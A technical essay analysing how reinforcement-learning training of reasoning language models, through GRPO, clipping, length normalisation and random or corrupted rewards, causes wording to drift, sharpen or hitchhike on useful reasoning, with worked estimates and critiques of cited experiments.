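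In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) state a theorem about a *bandit*, a problem in which the policy makes a single choice among several options, or arms. $K$ good arms each give a reward of 1, and one bad arm gives 0. The policy is trained without a KL penalty, using either GRPO or REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which here multiplies each update by the raw reward. According to the theorem, if the step size is small enough, the probability of one of the good arms is certain to approach 1. Dang and colleagues explain that once chance has reinforced one good arm, its probability rises at the expense of the others, and the updates become self-reinforcing.

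The proof first shows that the bad arm dies out, then compares the leading good arm with each rival. Let $u$ be the amount by which one update raises the leader's logit relative to a rival's. The update multiplies the rival's odds against the leader by $e^{-u}$, so these odds shrink on average only if the average of $e^{-u}$ is below 1. Lemma C.6 states that it is, but the lemma's proof shows only that the average of $e^{u}$ is above 1.

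The second statement doesn't imply the first. If $u$ is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, the averages of $e^u$ and $e^{-u}$ are both 1.005, so noise alone makes the rival's average odds go up. For small updates,

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-u}] \approx 1 - \mathbb{E}[u] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]$$

and the rival's odds shrink on average only if the leader's average gain is more than half the mean square of $u$. The proof establishes that the average gain is positive, which isn't enough.

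This gap affects the case that matters for neutral drift. Under REINFORCE, the leader's average gain over a rival is the product of the step size, the difference between their probabilities, and the probability of the bad arm. As the bad arm disappears, this gain goes to zero, but the noise remains. The theorem could still be true, especially for GRPO, where the noise also fades because groups without the bad arm produce no update. But if it is true, the reason is probably the systematic push towards the more common arm, and the theorem can't show that noise alone leads to fixation.

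In the exactly neutral case, noise alone does not make the model settle permanently on either word. The log-odds of "thus" are a *martingale*, meaning that their expected value after the next step is always their current value. A martingale with bounded steps must either settle at a finite value or swing without limit in both directions. The log-odds can't settle, because the steps don't shrink to zero near any finite value. If training continued forever with the same step size, on a problem that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, the log-odds would cross zero again and again, and the more likely word would keep switching between "so" and "thus".

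These exchanges would become very rare, however. The steps shrink near 0 and 1, so the probability stays near those values for long periods, and the share of time it spends between 1% and 99% falls towards zero. After a long enough run, one of the words would almost certainly be dominant, though not the same one in every run.

In a finite run, dominance of this kind can have the same effect as fixation. Suppose "so" has fallen to a probability of one in a million and the model makes this choice 100,000 times in the rest of the run. The chance that it never picks "so" again is then about 90%. Because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, a group in which every rollout has "thus" doesn't change the choice, at least through the choice's own parameter.

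### How small a difference has to be

Since hardly any two words lead to exactly the same success rate, the practical question is how long drift can outpace weak selection. Let $d$ be the average advantage of rollouts with "thus" minus the average advantage of rollouts with "so". Each update then raises the log-odds of "thus" by $s\,p(1-p)\,d$ on average. This push grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the random displacement grows with its square root. The two are equal after

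$$T = \frac{1}{G\,p(1-p)\,d^2}$$

updates. With groups of 16 and an even choice, this is 25 updates if $d = 0.1$, 2,500 if $d = 0.01$ and 250,000 if $d = 0.001$.

The step size doesn't affect when the crossover occurs, because it multiplies both the push and the noise, but it does determine how far the word has moved by then. With $d = 0.01$ and $s = 0.1$, the random displacement at the crossover is about 0.6, so drift has had a visible effect. With $s = 0.01$, the displacement is 0.06, and selection takes over before drift has a noticeable effect.

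Drift can move a word by a full unit of log-odds before selection overtakes it only if $d$ is smaller than about $s/G$, which is 0.006 for $s = 0.1$ and groups of 16. The advantage gap $d$ is roughly the difference in success rate divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If the model solves a problem half the time, its success rates with "so" and with "thus" would therefore have to be within 0.3 percentage points of each other, or within 0.03 points for $s = 0.01$.

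The biologists' rule of thumb gives the same limit. Under the natural gradient, it says that a word drifts if its selective advantage per update, $sd$, is below $s^2/G$, which is one divided by the effective population. Training with smaller steps therefore reduces the number of choices that are close enough to neutral to drift, as well as slowing the drift itself.

In an experiment by Rad and colleagues, a weak bias in the reward changed accuracy much more than pure noise did. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems with GRPO and deliberately corrupted the test results. Each run used groups of 8 rollouts and no KL penalty, and lasted 1,410 gradient steps. In one setting, correct and wrong programs both passed half the time, so the reward carried no information and every choice was neutral. Accuracy on 594 validation problems averaged 13.4% over five runs, 0.6 points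 above the untrained model, a difference that sampling error could explain. In another setting, wrong programs passed 60% of the time and correct ones 50%, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

If we treat "correct or wrong" as a single choice, the formula above puts the crossover in the second setting at about 27 updates, so 1,410 steps were more than enough for selection to outweigh drift. The collapse may exaggerate the effect of the corrupted verdicts, though. Rad and colleagues note that a deteriorating model may write longer responses, and the software gives no reward to responses that exceed the length limit.

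The stable accuracy in the neutral setting is also weak evidence that the wording stayed stable. Accuracy averages over hundreds of problems, so random changes in opposite directions would cancel out. A model could replace "so" with "thus" in half its contexts without changing its score.

### From one choice to a whole network

In practice, unlike in the calculations so far, choices share parameters and do not receive an update at every step. Rad and colleagues used 10,239 training problems and went through them twice, so a choice that occurred in only one problem would have received updates from two groups of rollouts. With $s = 0.1$, two groups of 8 would typically move its probability from 50% to about 50.6%. Any visible effect of drift in a run like this must therefore come from parameters that many contexts share.

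Suppose a single parameter controls the preference for "thus" over "so" everywhere, and the program averages the update over a batch of 512 rollouts. The batch size then replaces the group size in the calculation. With one use per rollout and $s = 0.1$, a typical displacement of 1 takes about 205,000 updates. If each rollout contains ten separate uses and the program adds up their gradients, the same displacement takes about 20,000 updates.

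Sharing a parameter across contexts helps selection even more. In the case with ten uses per rollout, an average advantage gap of 0.01 overtakes the noise after 8 updates. At a success rate of 50%, the words could drift by a full unit of log-odds only if they led to success rates within about 0.01 percentage points of each other. The advantage gap is averaged over all the contexts that share the parameter, so a word that helps in some and hurts in others could still be nearly neutral overall.

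Models also tend to stick with a word once they have used it. If a model is almost certain to repeat "thus" after writing it once, the later uses have probabilities close to 1 and contribute almost no gradient, so ten uses produce about as much noise as one. Repetition does make the drift more visible, because a moderate change in the probability of the first "thus" changes the wording of the whole response.

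The optimiser also affects how fast the noise adds up. Language-model training normally uses Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's usual size. If a gradient consists only of noise, a larger batch makes it smaller, but Adam scales it back up. After $T$ updates, the parameter has typically moved by the learning rate times $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the batch size, compared with the learning rate times $T$ for a consistent gradient.

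So under Adam, a larger batch does not slow the drift of a parameter whose gradient is all noise, whereas a larger population does slow genetic drift. A larger batch still makes a weak but consistent gradient easier to distinguish from the noise. It is uncertain how far this applies to actual wording, because each weight in a network affects many tokens. If a weight also receives a strong and consistent gradient, that gradient largely determines Adam's scaling, and larger batches do reduce the random part of the weight's movement.

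*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes a related effect in a toy model of several tasks that share a parameter. When the tasks are weakly coupled, noise dominates the gradient of the shared parameter. The growth of the shared pattern is proportional to the square of the coupling strength under plain gradient descent, but to the coupling strength under Adam. A coupling of 0.1 therefore reduces growth a hundredfold under gradient descent and tenfold under Adam. The push in this model is systematic and reinforces itself, so Adam's rescaling can also speed up changes that aren't neutral.

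### How large the steps are in practice

Token probabilities measured during training give some indication of which random walk real networks follow. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) examines the ratio between a sampled token's probability after an update and its probability when the model wrote it. If updates disturb the logits by a typical amount $\kappa$ that doesn't depend on the token's probability $p$, the variance of this ratio should be about $\kappa^2(1-p)^2$. Fitting the exponent on $1-p$ to training data gave 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2.

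If each token moved only because of its own gradient, the exponent should be near 4, since the gradient on a sampled token's logit is proportional to $1-p$. The measured value suggests that most of a token's movement comes from updates to other tokens, through shared parameters. In that case, the steps in log-odds don't shrink as a word becomes common or rare, and a word can drift even when no rollout in the batch contains it. With steps of 0.0125 in log-odds, a choice between two words that starts even would reach 90% for one of them after about 31,000 updates on average, and 99% after about 135,000. This is faster than the plain gradient in the table above and slower than the natural gradient, and it still wouldn't fix either word permanently.

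Some of this movement is useful learning, so $\kappa$ can only give an upper limit on the size of the random steps. It also does not show whether successive steps are independent. The same paper compares training with 2 and with 16 updates per rollout. When a program reuses rollouts for several updates, each update repeats the same accidental association between word and reward. Sixteen updates on the same rollouts can therefore move a word almost sixteen times as far as one update, compared with about four times for independent steps, until clipping limits the movement.

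Training programs often record the KL divergence, which can provide another upper limit. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on algorithmic reasoning, uses the standard approximation that a small update produces a divergence of half the squared step, weighted by the Fisher information. For a choice between two words the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta z)^2$$

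At an even choice, the step in log-odds is therefore the square root of eight times the divergence. With groups of 16, a step size $s$ of 0.1 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.00002 per update, and a step size of 0.01 to about 0.0000002. If the divergence measured at even choices were 0.0001 per update, $s$ would be at most about 0.23. A typical displacement of 1 in log-odds would then take at least 1,250 updates if the steps were independent.

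Logs usually record the average divergence over all tokens, including many that the model was almost certain to write. Those tokens contribute little, so the divergence at tokens where the model had a real choice can be higher than the average. If a fifth of the tokens account for all the divergence, the divergence at those tokens is five times the average, and the minimum number of updates falls from 1,250 to 250.

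The clipping range is a much looser guide. With the common setting of 0.2, clipping stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. For a token that starts at 50%, that point is 60%, a change of 0.4 in log-odds, or 32 times the typical step in the first example. As Mao and colleagues point out, clipping puts no hard bound on the change in the parameters. A single step can overshoot the range, and updates to other tokens can push the probability further. *PRIME* nevertheless treats clipping as a guarantee that the new probability stays within the range.

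Over the 1,410 steps that Rad and colleagues used, an even choice would reach a typical displacement of 1 if each update changed its log-odds by about 0.027. With groups of 8, this corresponds to $s = 0.15$ and a divergence of about 0.00009 per update at that choice. A change of this size is a fifteenth of the clipping range, so clipping alone doesn't rule out noticeable drift in a run of this length.

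The divergence between the final model and the starting model limits how widespread such drift can have been. A choice that goes from 50% to 73% adds about 0.11 to the total divergence. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token over the final model's responses, then at most about 9% of those tokens can be choices that started at 50% and moved that far, even if drift caused all of the divergence.

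## When the push is not random: clipping, sharpening and length

The estimates so far assume that updates to a neutral choice average zero. This holds for the bare policy gradient, but several common features of training push neutral wording in a particular direction. Over a long training run, even a slight, steady push can matter because it eventually outweighs the noise.

### Clipping

Training often makes several updates on the same batch of rollouts, and clipping limits the later updates. At the common setting of 0.2, successful rollouts stop raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its original value, and failed rollouts stop lowering it at 0.8 times. Clipping does not affect the first update, because no probability has moved yet.

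Suppose the model writes "thus" 90% of the time and "so" 10% of the time. The upper limit for "thus" would be 108%, which it can never reach, but the upper limit for "so" is 12%. Above 12%, only failed rollouts with "so" count, and the average push on "so" is downward. Below 8%, only successful ones count, and the average push is upward.

Both limits therefore push "so" back towards 10%, but not equally. Going from 10% to 12% takes a change of 0.20 in log-odds, and going from 10% to 8% takes 0.25, so random movement reaches the upper limit sooner. The push is also about 43% stronger just above the upper limit than just below the lower one, because the objective multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. On balance, clipping makes "so" rarer and the common word more common. If both words start at 50%, the limits are 60% and 40% for each, and clipping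 favours neither.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for a full vocabulary. They work with *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the next token. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 for an even choice between two. If the advantage is independent of the token and symmetric about zero, the unclipped part of the update has no effect on entropy to first order in the learning rate. What remains is

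$$\Delta H \;\propto\; c_{\text{low}}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Q]-\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\text{low}]\bigr)\;-\;c_{\text{high}}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Q]-\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\text{high}]\bigr)$$

Here $c_{\text{low}}$ is the probability that a token drawn from the current policy has fallen below its lower limit, and $c_{\text{high}}$ is the probability that it has risen above its upper limit. $Q$ is $\pi(\log \pi + H)$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability and $H$ is the entropy at that position. $Q$ is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, and its average over the policy is never negative. If the tokens outside the limits are rare, both brackets are positive, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it.

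Tokens outside the limits are rare when a single token has nearly all the probability. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Park and colleagues found that one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. For a threshold of 99%, the shares were 63% and 86%. The 99% threshold is more relevant because the proof requires the leading token to have about 98.7% of the probability when the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. The theorem therefore covers most positions in a response, but not those where several wordings are plausible. The two-word calculation above is a better guide for those positions.

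The theorem also assumes that each position has its own parameters. To check the result in a real network trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, Park and colleagues copied a Qwen2.5-3B model after its first update on a batch and made the second update with different clipping rules. They did this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 per token, the upper limit reduced it by about 0.0015, and the two together reduced it by about 0.0009. If later updates had the same effect, 100 of them would remove 0.09, an eighth of the entropy of an even two-way choice.

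These figures come from training with real rewards, where clipping acts alongside selection. Removing the upper limit raised the share of maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, averaged over four benchmarks and three runs. Its accuracy per attempt stayed at about 38%. The upper limit must therefore remove some variety that helps the model solve problems, not just variety in wording.

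Clipping with equal limits mostly works against strange language, because it reinforces the common word, which is usually the ordinary one, at least early in training. Raising the upper limit weakens this push towards common words and leaves more room for drift. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this to preserve variety, and many later projects have copied it. A tight lower limit goes further and favours rare tokens. Park and colleagues tested 15 combinations of limits, and entropy exploded in all three runs that set the lower limit at 0.1.

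### Why the most common response can win

Clipping isn't the only cause of a preference for common text. According to Rad and colleagues, if several types of response are all correct, plain GRPO converges to the one that was most probable at the start, even though the reward doesn't distinguish them. This is compatible with the zero average push on a neutral choice because the two cases differ in which parameters the update can change.

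Suppose each type of response has its own logit. The average change in the logit of type $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_i] = s\,p_i\,a_i$$

where $p_i$ is its probability and $a_i$ its average advantage. Every correct type has the same $a_i$, so the logit of a common one rises faster than that of a rare one. If the model gives one correct type with probability 40%, another with 20%, and a wrong answer otherwise, the advantage of a correct rollout is about 0.82. The log-odds of the first correct type over the second then rise by $0.16s$ per update. At $s = 0.1$ and at the initial rate, a full unit takes about 60 updates, whereas random steps need thousands.

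This explains why Rad and colleagues disagree with Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in whose model the ratio between the probabilities of two correct solutions stays constant on average. The ratio does stay constant under the natural gradient, which changes the log-probabilities of all correct solutions at the same rate. Under the plain gradient, the extra factor $p_i$ shifts the ratio toward the more common solution.

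Wrong responses also contain "so" and "thus", and among these the effect is reversed: the more common a wrong type is, the faster its logit falls. Suppose that there are four types of response, one for each combination of word and outcome, and that the word has no effect on the outcome. If $q$ is the success rate and $u$ the share of responses with "so", the log-odds of "so" over "thus" change on average by

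$$s\,(2q-1)\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,(2u-1)$$

per update. The more common word gains if the model succeeds more than half the time, loses if it succeeds less than half the time, and does neither at exactly half. With "so" in two thirds of responses and a success rate of 90%, the gain is $0.08s$ per update. So a word that doesn't affect reward can still spread, if the parameters tie it to complete responses.

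The effect disappears if the choice of word has its own parameter, because rollouts with "so" then compete only with rollouts that reached the same point and continued with "thus", and their pushes cancel on average. It also disappears if every exact text has its own logit, because a response of several hundred tokens almost never recurs word for word, and the difference between two tiny probabilities is negligible. Rad and colleagues get a strong effect because they group responses into a few recurring types.

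A transformer lies between these cases. Because it chooses one token at a time, the direct push on "so" and "thus" averages to zero. But the same weights also influence the rest of the response, so whole responses also compete to some extent.

A common word can also gain an advantage indirectly. If a model writes "so" 80% of the time and "thus" otherwise, the text that follows "so" gets four times as much training and may improve sooner. Suppose that at some point the model succeeds 60% of the time after "so" and 55% after "thus". The choice is then no longer neutral, and with groups of 16 rollouts, selection for "so" overtakes the noise after about 40 updates, even though its only initial advantage was being more common. The size of such gaps depends on how well learning transfers between the two contexts. Transfer should be nearly complete for synonyms in otherwise identical text, but it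 might be much weaker between two different ways of setting out a proof.

Rad and colleagues' result therefore probably applies better to strategies and formats than to connectives. It also depends on the starting probabilities. Like clipping, sharpening will likely make ordinary wording more dominant, unless drift or selection has already made an odd phrase common, in which case sharpening would reinforce that phrase.

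### Length

Standard GRPO, as used in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), divides each rollout's loss by its number of tokens. A token in a correct 100-token response therefore gets ten times as strong a push as a token in a correct 1,000-token response.

This doesn't automatically favour short responses. Suppose the model chooses early between a short and a long style, both styles succeed equally often, and correct and wrong responses within each style have the same length. Successes favour the short style, because its tokens get the larger positive push, but failures cancel this exactly by favouring the long style, whose tokens get the smaller negative push.

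The effects of dividing by response length no longer cancel once the outcome is settled. Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct, so each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77. One wrong rollout has already made a fatal error, and the model can either finish at 1,000 tokens or add another 1,000 tokens of filler. The choice is neutral because the rollout fails either way, but adding the filler halves the penalty on each token. If the model is equally likely to do either at first, the average update favours filler, and the push exceeds the noise after about nine updates from rollouts that reach this point. In a rollout that is certain to succeed, dividing by length favours stopping early.

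Dividing by length therefore makes failed reasoning longer and successful reasoning shorter, even when the extra length doesn't affect the reward. Dr. GRPO removes this bias by dropping the division by length, and it also drops the division by the standard deviation. Without the length division, finishing and adding filler get the same penalty in a rollout that will fail either way, so the average push returns to zero.

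Training can also push consistently for or against an early choice if correct and wrong responses tend to differ in length. Suppose half of all rollouts succeed, correct ones run to 1,000 tokens and wrong ones to 2,000, and a certain phrase makes every response 10% longer. The phrase reduces the large positive pushes from correct responses by more than it reduces the small negative pushes from wrong ones. With groups of 16, the resulting push against the phrase exceeds the noise after roughly 300 updates. If correct responses were longer than wrong ones, the push would favour the phrase.

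This bias affects choices that change the length of a response. If "so" and "thus" lead to equally long continuations, the average push on each is still zero, although individual pushes are larger in short responses. Length normalisation could explain why repetitive or rambling text grows in failed rollouts, but not why one synonym would replace another.

### Sampling from a slightly different model

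*Top-p sampling* also creates a mismatch between sampler and trainer, which is the source of the bias that Han and Hu describe. It draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability such as 90%. If "thus" has a probability of 95%, the sampler always writes "thus", although the trainer still assigns some probability to "so".

In general, let $p'$ be the sampler's probability of "thus" and $p$ the trainer's. If a fraction $f$ of the rollouts reach the choice, and their average advantage is $\bar a$, the average change in log-odds is

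$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = s\,f\,\bar a\,(p' - p)$$

If every rollout in the group reaches the choice, $\bar a$ is zero and there is no bias. Later in a response, the rollouts that reach a given point may earn more or less reward than the rest of the group. With top-p sampling, "thus" then becomes more likely at points that mostly good rollouts reach and less likely at points that mostly bad ones reach, even though the model never sampled the alternative. As a result, wording becomes more uniform in good reasoning and more varied in bad reasoning.

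Small numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer have the same kind of effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the sampler gives "thus" a probability of 51% and the trainer gives it 50%. Suppose also that eight of 16 rollouts reach the choice, and that three quarters of those eight succeed, compared with half of the whole group. If the mismatch always had the same sign, its push would overtake the noise after about 1,250 updates. If the sign varied from batch to batch, it would mostly add noise.

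The usual correction, a ratio of the two probabilities, can't fix top-p sampling, because no weight can restore a word that the sampler never produces. These are calculations, not measurements, so the size of the effect in real training is uncertain. Top-p sampling can't explain the results on clipping, because Park and colleagues trained without it and at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

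### Training on coin tosses

Random-reward training replaces the verifier with a coin toss, which makes every token choice neutral, including choices that determine whether the answer is right. It also removes most of the pushes described above, because sharpening, length normalisation and sampling mismatch all need the advantage to be related to the response. Clipping still has an effect because it depends on how far a token's probability has already moved. Random rewards are therefore a good way to observe clipping and noise without selection.

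Under these conditions, clipping reduced entropy in all three models that Park and colleagues trained, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They set both clipping limits at 0.2 for Qwen and Llama, and at 0.1 for OLMo because it changed slowly at 0.2. In Qwen, entropy also fell with coin-flip rewards biased to 30% or 70%, and with rewards drawn from a normal distribution. Removing only the upper limit made entropy rise. These effects were still clearly visible after adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001.

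In a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with random initial weights, by contrast, entropy varied by only about 0.00005 over 30 passes through the data. Such a model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so there is no dominant token for clipping to favour. This result supports Park and colleagues' explanation that the bias comes from the lopsided probabilities of a pretrained model.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with groups of 16, clipping limits of 0.2 and no KL penalty. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, although clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

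Random updates alone could explain why entropy rises without clipping. Chen and colleagues calculate that for a two-way choice, random updates reduce entropy on average when the likelier option has less than 82.4% of the probability, and increase it above that. This follows from the shape of the entropy curve. For example, if an option at 95% moves up or down by one unit of log-odds, it ends at 98% or 87%, and the average entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Since most positions in a response have a strongly dominant token, random updates should usually raise the average entropy. Chen and colleagues derive their result for a natural-gradient update, but the 82.4% threshold is the same for the plain gradient, because both move the log-odds symmetrically.

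Without clipping, random updates on average give more probability to rare wording. With equal clipping limits, that tendency can reverse. Entropy alone doesn't identify the words involved, because a model could replace one dominant phrase with another and end with the same entropy.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random rewards substantially improved Qwen-Math models on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems. Several other model families did not improve much, and the base Llama models got worse. The paper attributed the gains to the upper clipping limit, which allows a token with a probability of 50% to rise by 10 percentage points but a token at 1% to rise by only 0.2. The limit might therefore amplify habits that the model already has, and Qwen-Math would have improved because its habits happened to be good ones.

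Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Tighter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1 had similarly mixed results, and successful runs ended at about 70% accuracy whatever the limit. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy in 100 steps without clipping, but its gradients exploded at around step 150. On harder training problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement, while the R1-distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B made early gains.

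The gains without clipping are good evidence that clipping isn't necessary for improvement. Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing. They calculate that under their settings the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful signal. But under random rewards the unclipped part averages zero, while a consistent push accumulates. If the steps are independent, a consistent push one seventeenth the size of the noise has as large a total effect as the noise after about 290 updates. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a cumulative effect of clipping, although clipping could also be too inconsistent to have one.

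Chen and colleagues base their own explanation on the mistakes that a coin toss makes. They define the damage to a group as the total advantage its correct rollouts would get from a true verifier, minus the total they get from the coin. The average damage is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, where $n_c$ is the number of correct rollouts. Once more than half are correct, the damage shrinks as the model gets better, and they infer that strong models benefit more. However, the average advantage of the correct rollouts under a coin toss is zero for every $n_c$. The damage shrinks only because correct rollouts would get less total advantage from a true verifier. The same analysis gives the damage a variance of $n_c(G-n_c)/4G$, which helps explain why results fluctuate less for strong models, but not why accuracy should rise.

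Another possibility is that the gains come from memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found signs that Qwen2.5 had seen benchmark problems before. Mao and colleagues report that in that study, correct rewards produced lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic but random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that retrieve memorised answers and others that adapt to them. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which builds part of the conclusion into the selection of questions.

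Memorisation can't easily explain Mao and colleagues' own results, because they tested OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic problems. They compared checkpoints from its pretraining and from *mid-training*, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. After 500 steps of training with random rewards, the last pretraining checkpoint gained an average of 4.3 percentage points from a start of 2.5%, while an early mid-training checkpoint gained 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%. Four of that mid-training checkpoint's eight runs produced most of its gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 points for only three.

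We would expect such a spread from large random movements. Mao and colleagues prove that the average gradient is zero, but the average accuracy can still change because accuracy isn't a linear function of the parameters. A model at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so equal and opposite movements in the parameters may well improve its accuracy on average.

Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on the same stored rollouts, with the same coin tosses, to separate the effect of the starting model from that of its rollouts. Each row below summarises 16 runs of 500 updates.

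| Source of the rollouts | Model trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

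The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts, so the same random rewards on the same text can have very different effects depending on what the model has already learned. The best run used rollouts from a model that solved only 2.5% of the problems, which makes it unlikely that the trained model improved just by copying good answers.

We estimated earlier that a single choice between two words, controlled by its own parameter, would take about 6,400 updates to change visibly. In these results, 500 updates without any information about correctness sometimes greatly changed what a model could do. This is probably because the updates changed parameters that affect the whole response, such as those that determine whether the model works through a problem step by step and ends with an answer in the right format. If so, random updates can change broad patterns in a model's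 responses much faster than they replace individual words.

A further experiment suggests that the prompt limits which habits change. Mao and colleagues took a later mid-training checkpoint, with 20.5% accuracy, and replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, some of the 32 runs improved, and the best reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every evaluation. Random updates could thus change how the model did arithmetic far more when the text looked like an attempt at a maths problem than when it was meaningless.

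## Useless text that is reinforced because it accompanies success

Coin-toss rewards are unrelated to what a model writes. With a real verifier, some useless text appears more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, and it can be reinforced as a result. This is the main alternative to pure drift as an explanation of strange wording.

Geneticists call the corresponding process *hitchhiking*, which John Maynard Smith and John Haigh described mathematically in 1974. Suppose a useful mutation arises on a chromosome that also carries allele A, a neutral variant with a frequency of 5%. Offspring inherit long stretches of chromosome in one piece, so most of those that inherit the mutation also inherit A. As the mutation spreads, A can rise from 5% to nearly 100% without affecting survival. Only recombination, in which paired chromosomes exchange pieces, separates the mutation from A.

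In a reasoning model, a useful line of reasoning corresponds to the mutation, and a verbal habit corresponds to allele A. Suppose the model often writes "hmm" after setting up the right equation. If the answer is correct, the equation and the "hmm" get the same positive advantage.

### What the habit gains on average

Suppose half of all rollouts contain the right equation. Those rollouts succeed 80% of the time, and the others succeed 20% of the time. The model writes "hmm" after 40% of right equations and 10% of wrong ones. The word has no effect on success, but rollouts that contain it succeed 68% of the time, compared with 44% for rollouts without it.

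Let $m$ be the share of rollouts with the right equation, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the average advantages with and without it. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities of "hmm" in the two cases, and let $h$ be 1 if a rollout contains "hmm" and 0 otherwise. The covariance of habit and advantage is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,h) = m(1-m)\,(a_1-a_0)\,(p_1-p_0)$$

George Price showed in 1970 that selection changes the average of a trait by its covariance with relative fitness. The same rule holds for small natural-gradient updates. In large groups the average advantages here are +0.6 and −0.6, so the covariance between "hmm" and advantage is 0.25 × 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.09. With a step size of 0.1, the overall frequency of "hmm" rises by about 0.9 percentage points per update at first.

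Among rollouts with the right equation, those with "hmm" succeed as often as those without it, so the updates to its probability cancel, as they did for "so" and "thus". The probability of "hmm" after a right equation therefore stays at 40%. Its overall frequency still rises, from 25% to at most 40%, because right equations become more common. Allele A could reach nearly 100% because it stays attached to the mutation, whereas the sampler draws the words after the equation afresh in every rollout, which has much the same effect as frequent recombination.

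The sampler picks each token at random given the preceding text, so every token choice is a randomised experiment. If, after the same text, one token is followed by success more often than another, the token must be the cause, perhaps through its effect on what the model writes next. Useless text can therefore be associated with success only across responses with different preceding text.

For "hmm" to become more likely after the same text, the habit and the reasoning have to share parameters. Suppose one parameter controls both, so that each unit it adds to the log-odds of the right equation also adds $c$ units to the log-odds of "hmm". Its average update is

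$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi] = s\,m(1-m)\,(a_1-a_0)$$

where $\phi$ is the parameter and $s$ the step size. In the example this is 0.03 per update at $s = 0.1$. If $c = 0.1$, the log-odds of "hmm" rise by 0.003 per update, and by 0.46 in total by the time right equations have gone from 50% to 99% of rollouts. The probability of "hmm" then goes from 40% to 51% after a right equation and from 10% to 15% after a wrong one. Geneticists call it *pleiotropy* when one gene affects several traits like this.

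If $c$ is negative, the same training makes "hmm" rarer. A habit that appears next to good reasoning therefore does not necessarily spread to new contexts. Whether it spreads also depends on how the network represents the habit and the reasoning.

Both effects fade as the useful reasoning becomes universal. When 99% of rollouts contain the right equation, $m(1-m)$ is a twenty-fifth of its value at 50%. They also fade if the equation stops mattering, because $a_1 - a_0$ goes to zero. If the habit becomes as common in failures as in successes, its covariance with the advantage is zero and its frequency no longer rises along with the reasoning, although a shared parameter can still make it more likely. None of these changes reverses the habit's earlier gains, and from then on its frequency only drifts.

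Finer credit assignment doesn't necessarily help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes dense rewards that add a term for each token to the rollout's advantage, giving more credit to steps that seem to improve the chance of success. This would make the correct equation common in rollouts sooner, but a habit tied to it by shared parameters would be reinforced just as much in the process.

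### A needless search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested how far a useful action spreads to tasks where it is useless. They trained a language model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running Python code. In each run they added an irrelevant tag to all the factual questions. They then added the same tag to maths problems.

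When a tag resembling a web-index reference was present, the trained model searched the web on 40.1% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with 0.9% without the tag. On the harder DeepMath problems, it searched on 22.6% with the tag and 2.7% without it. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a needless search lowered the reward only if it led to a mistake.

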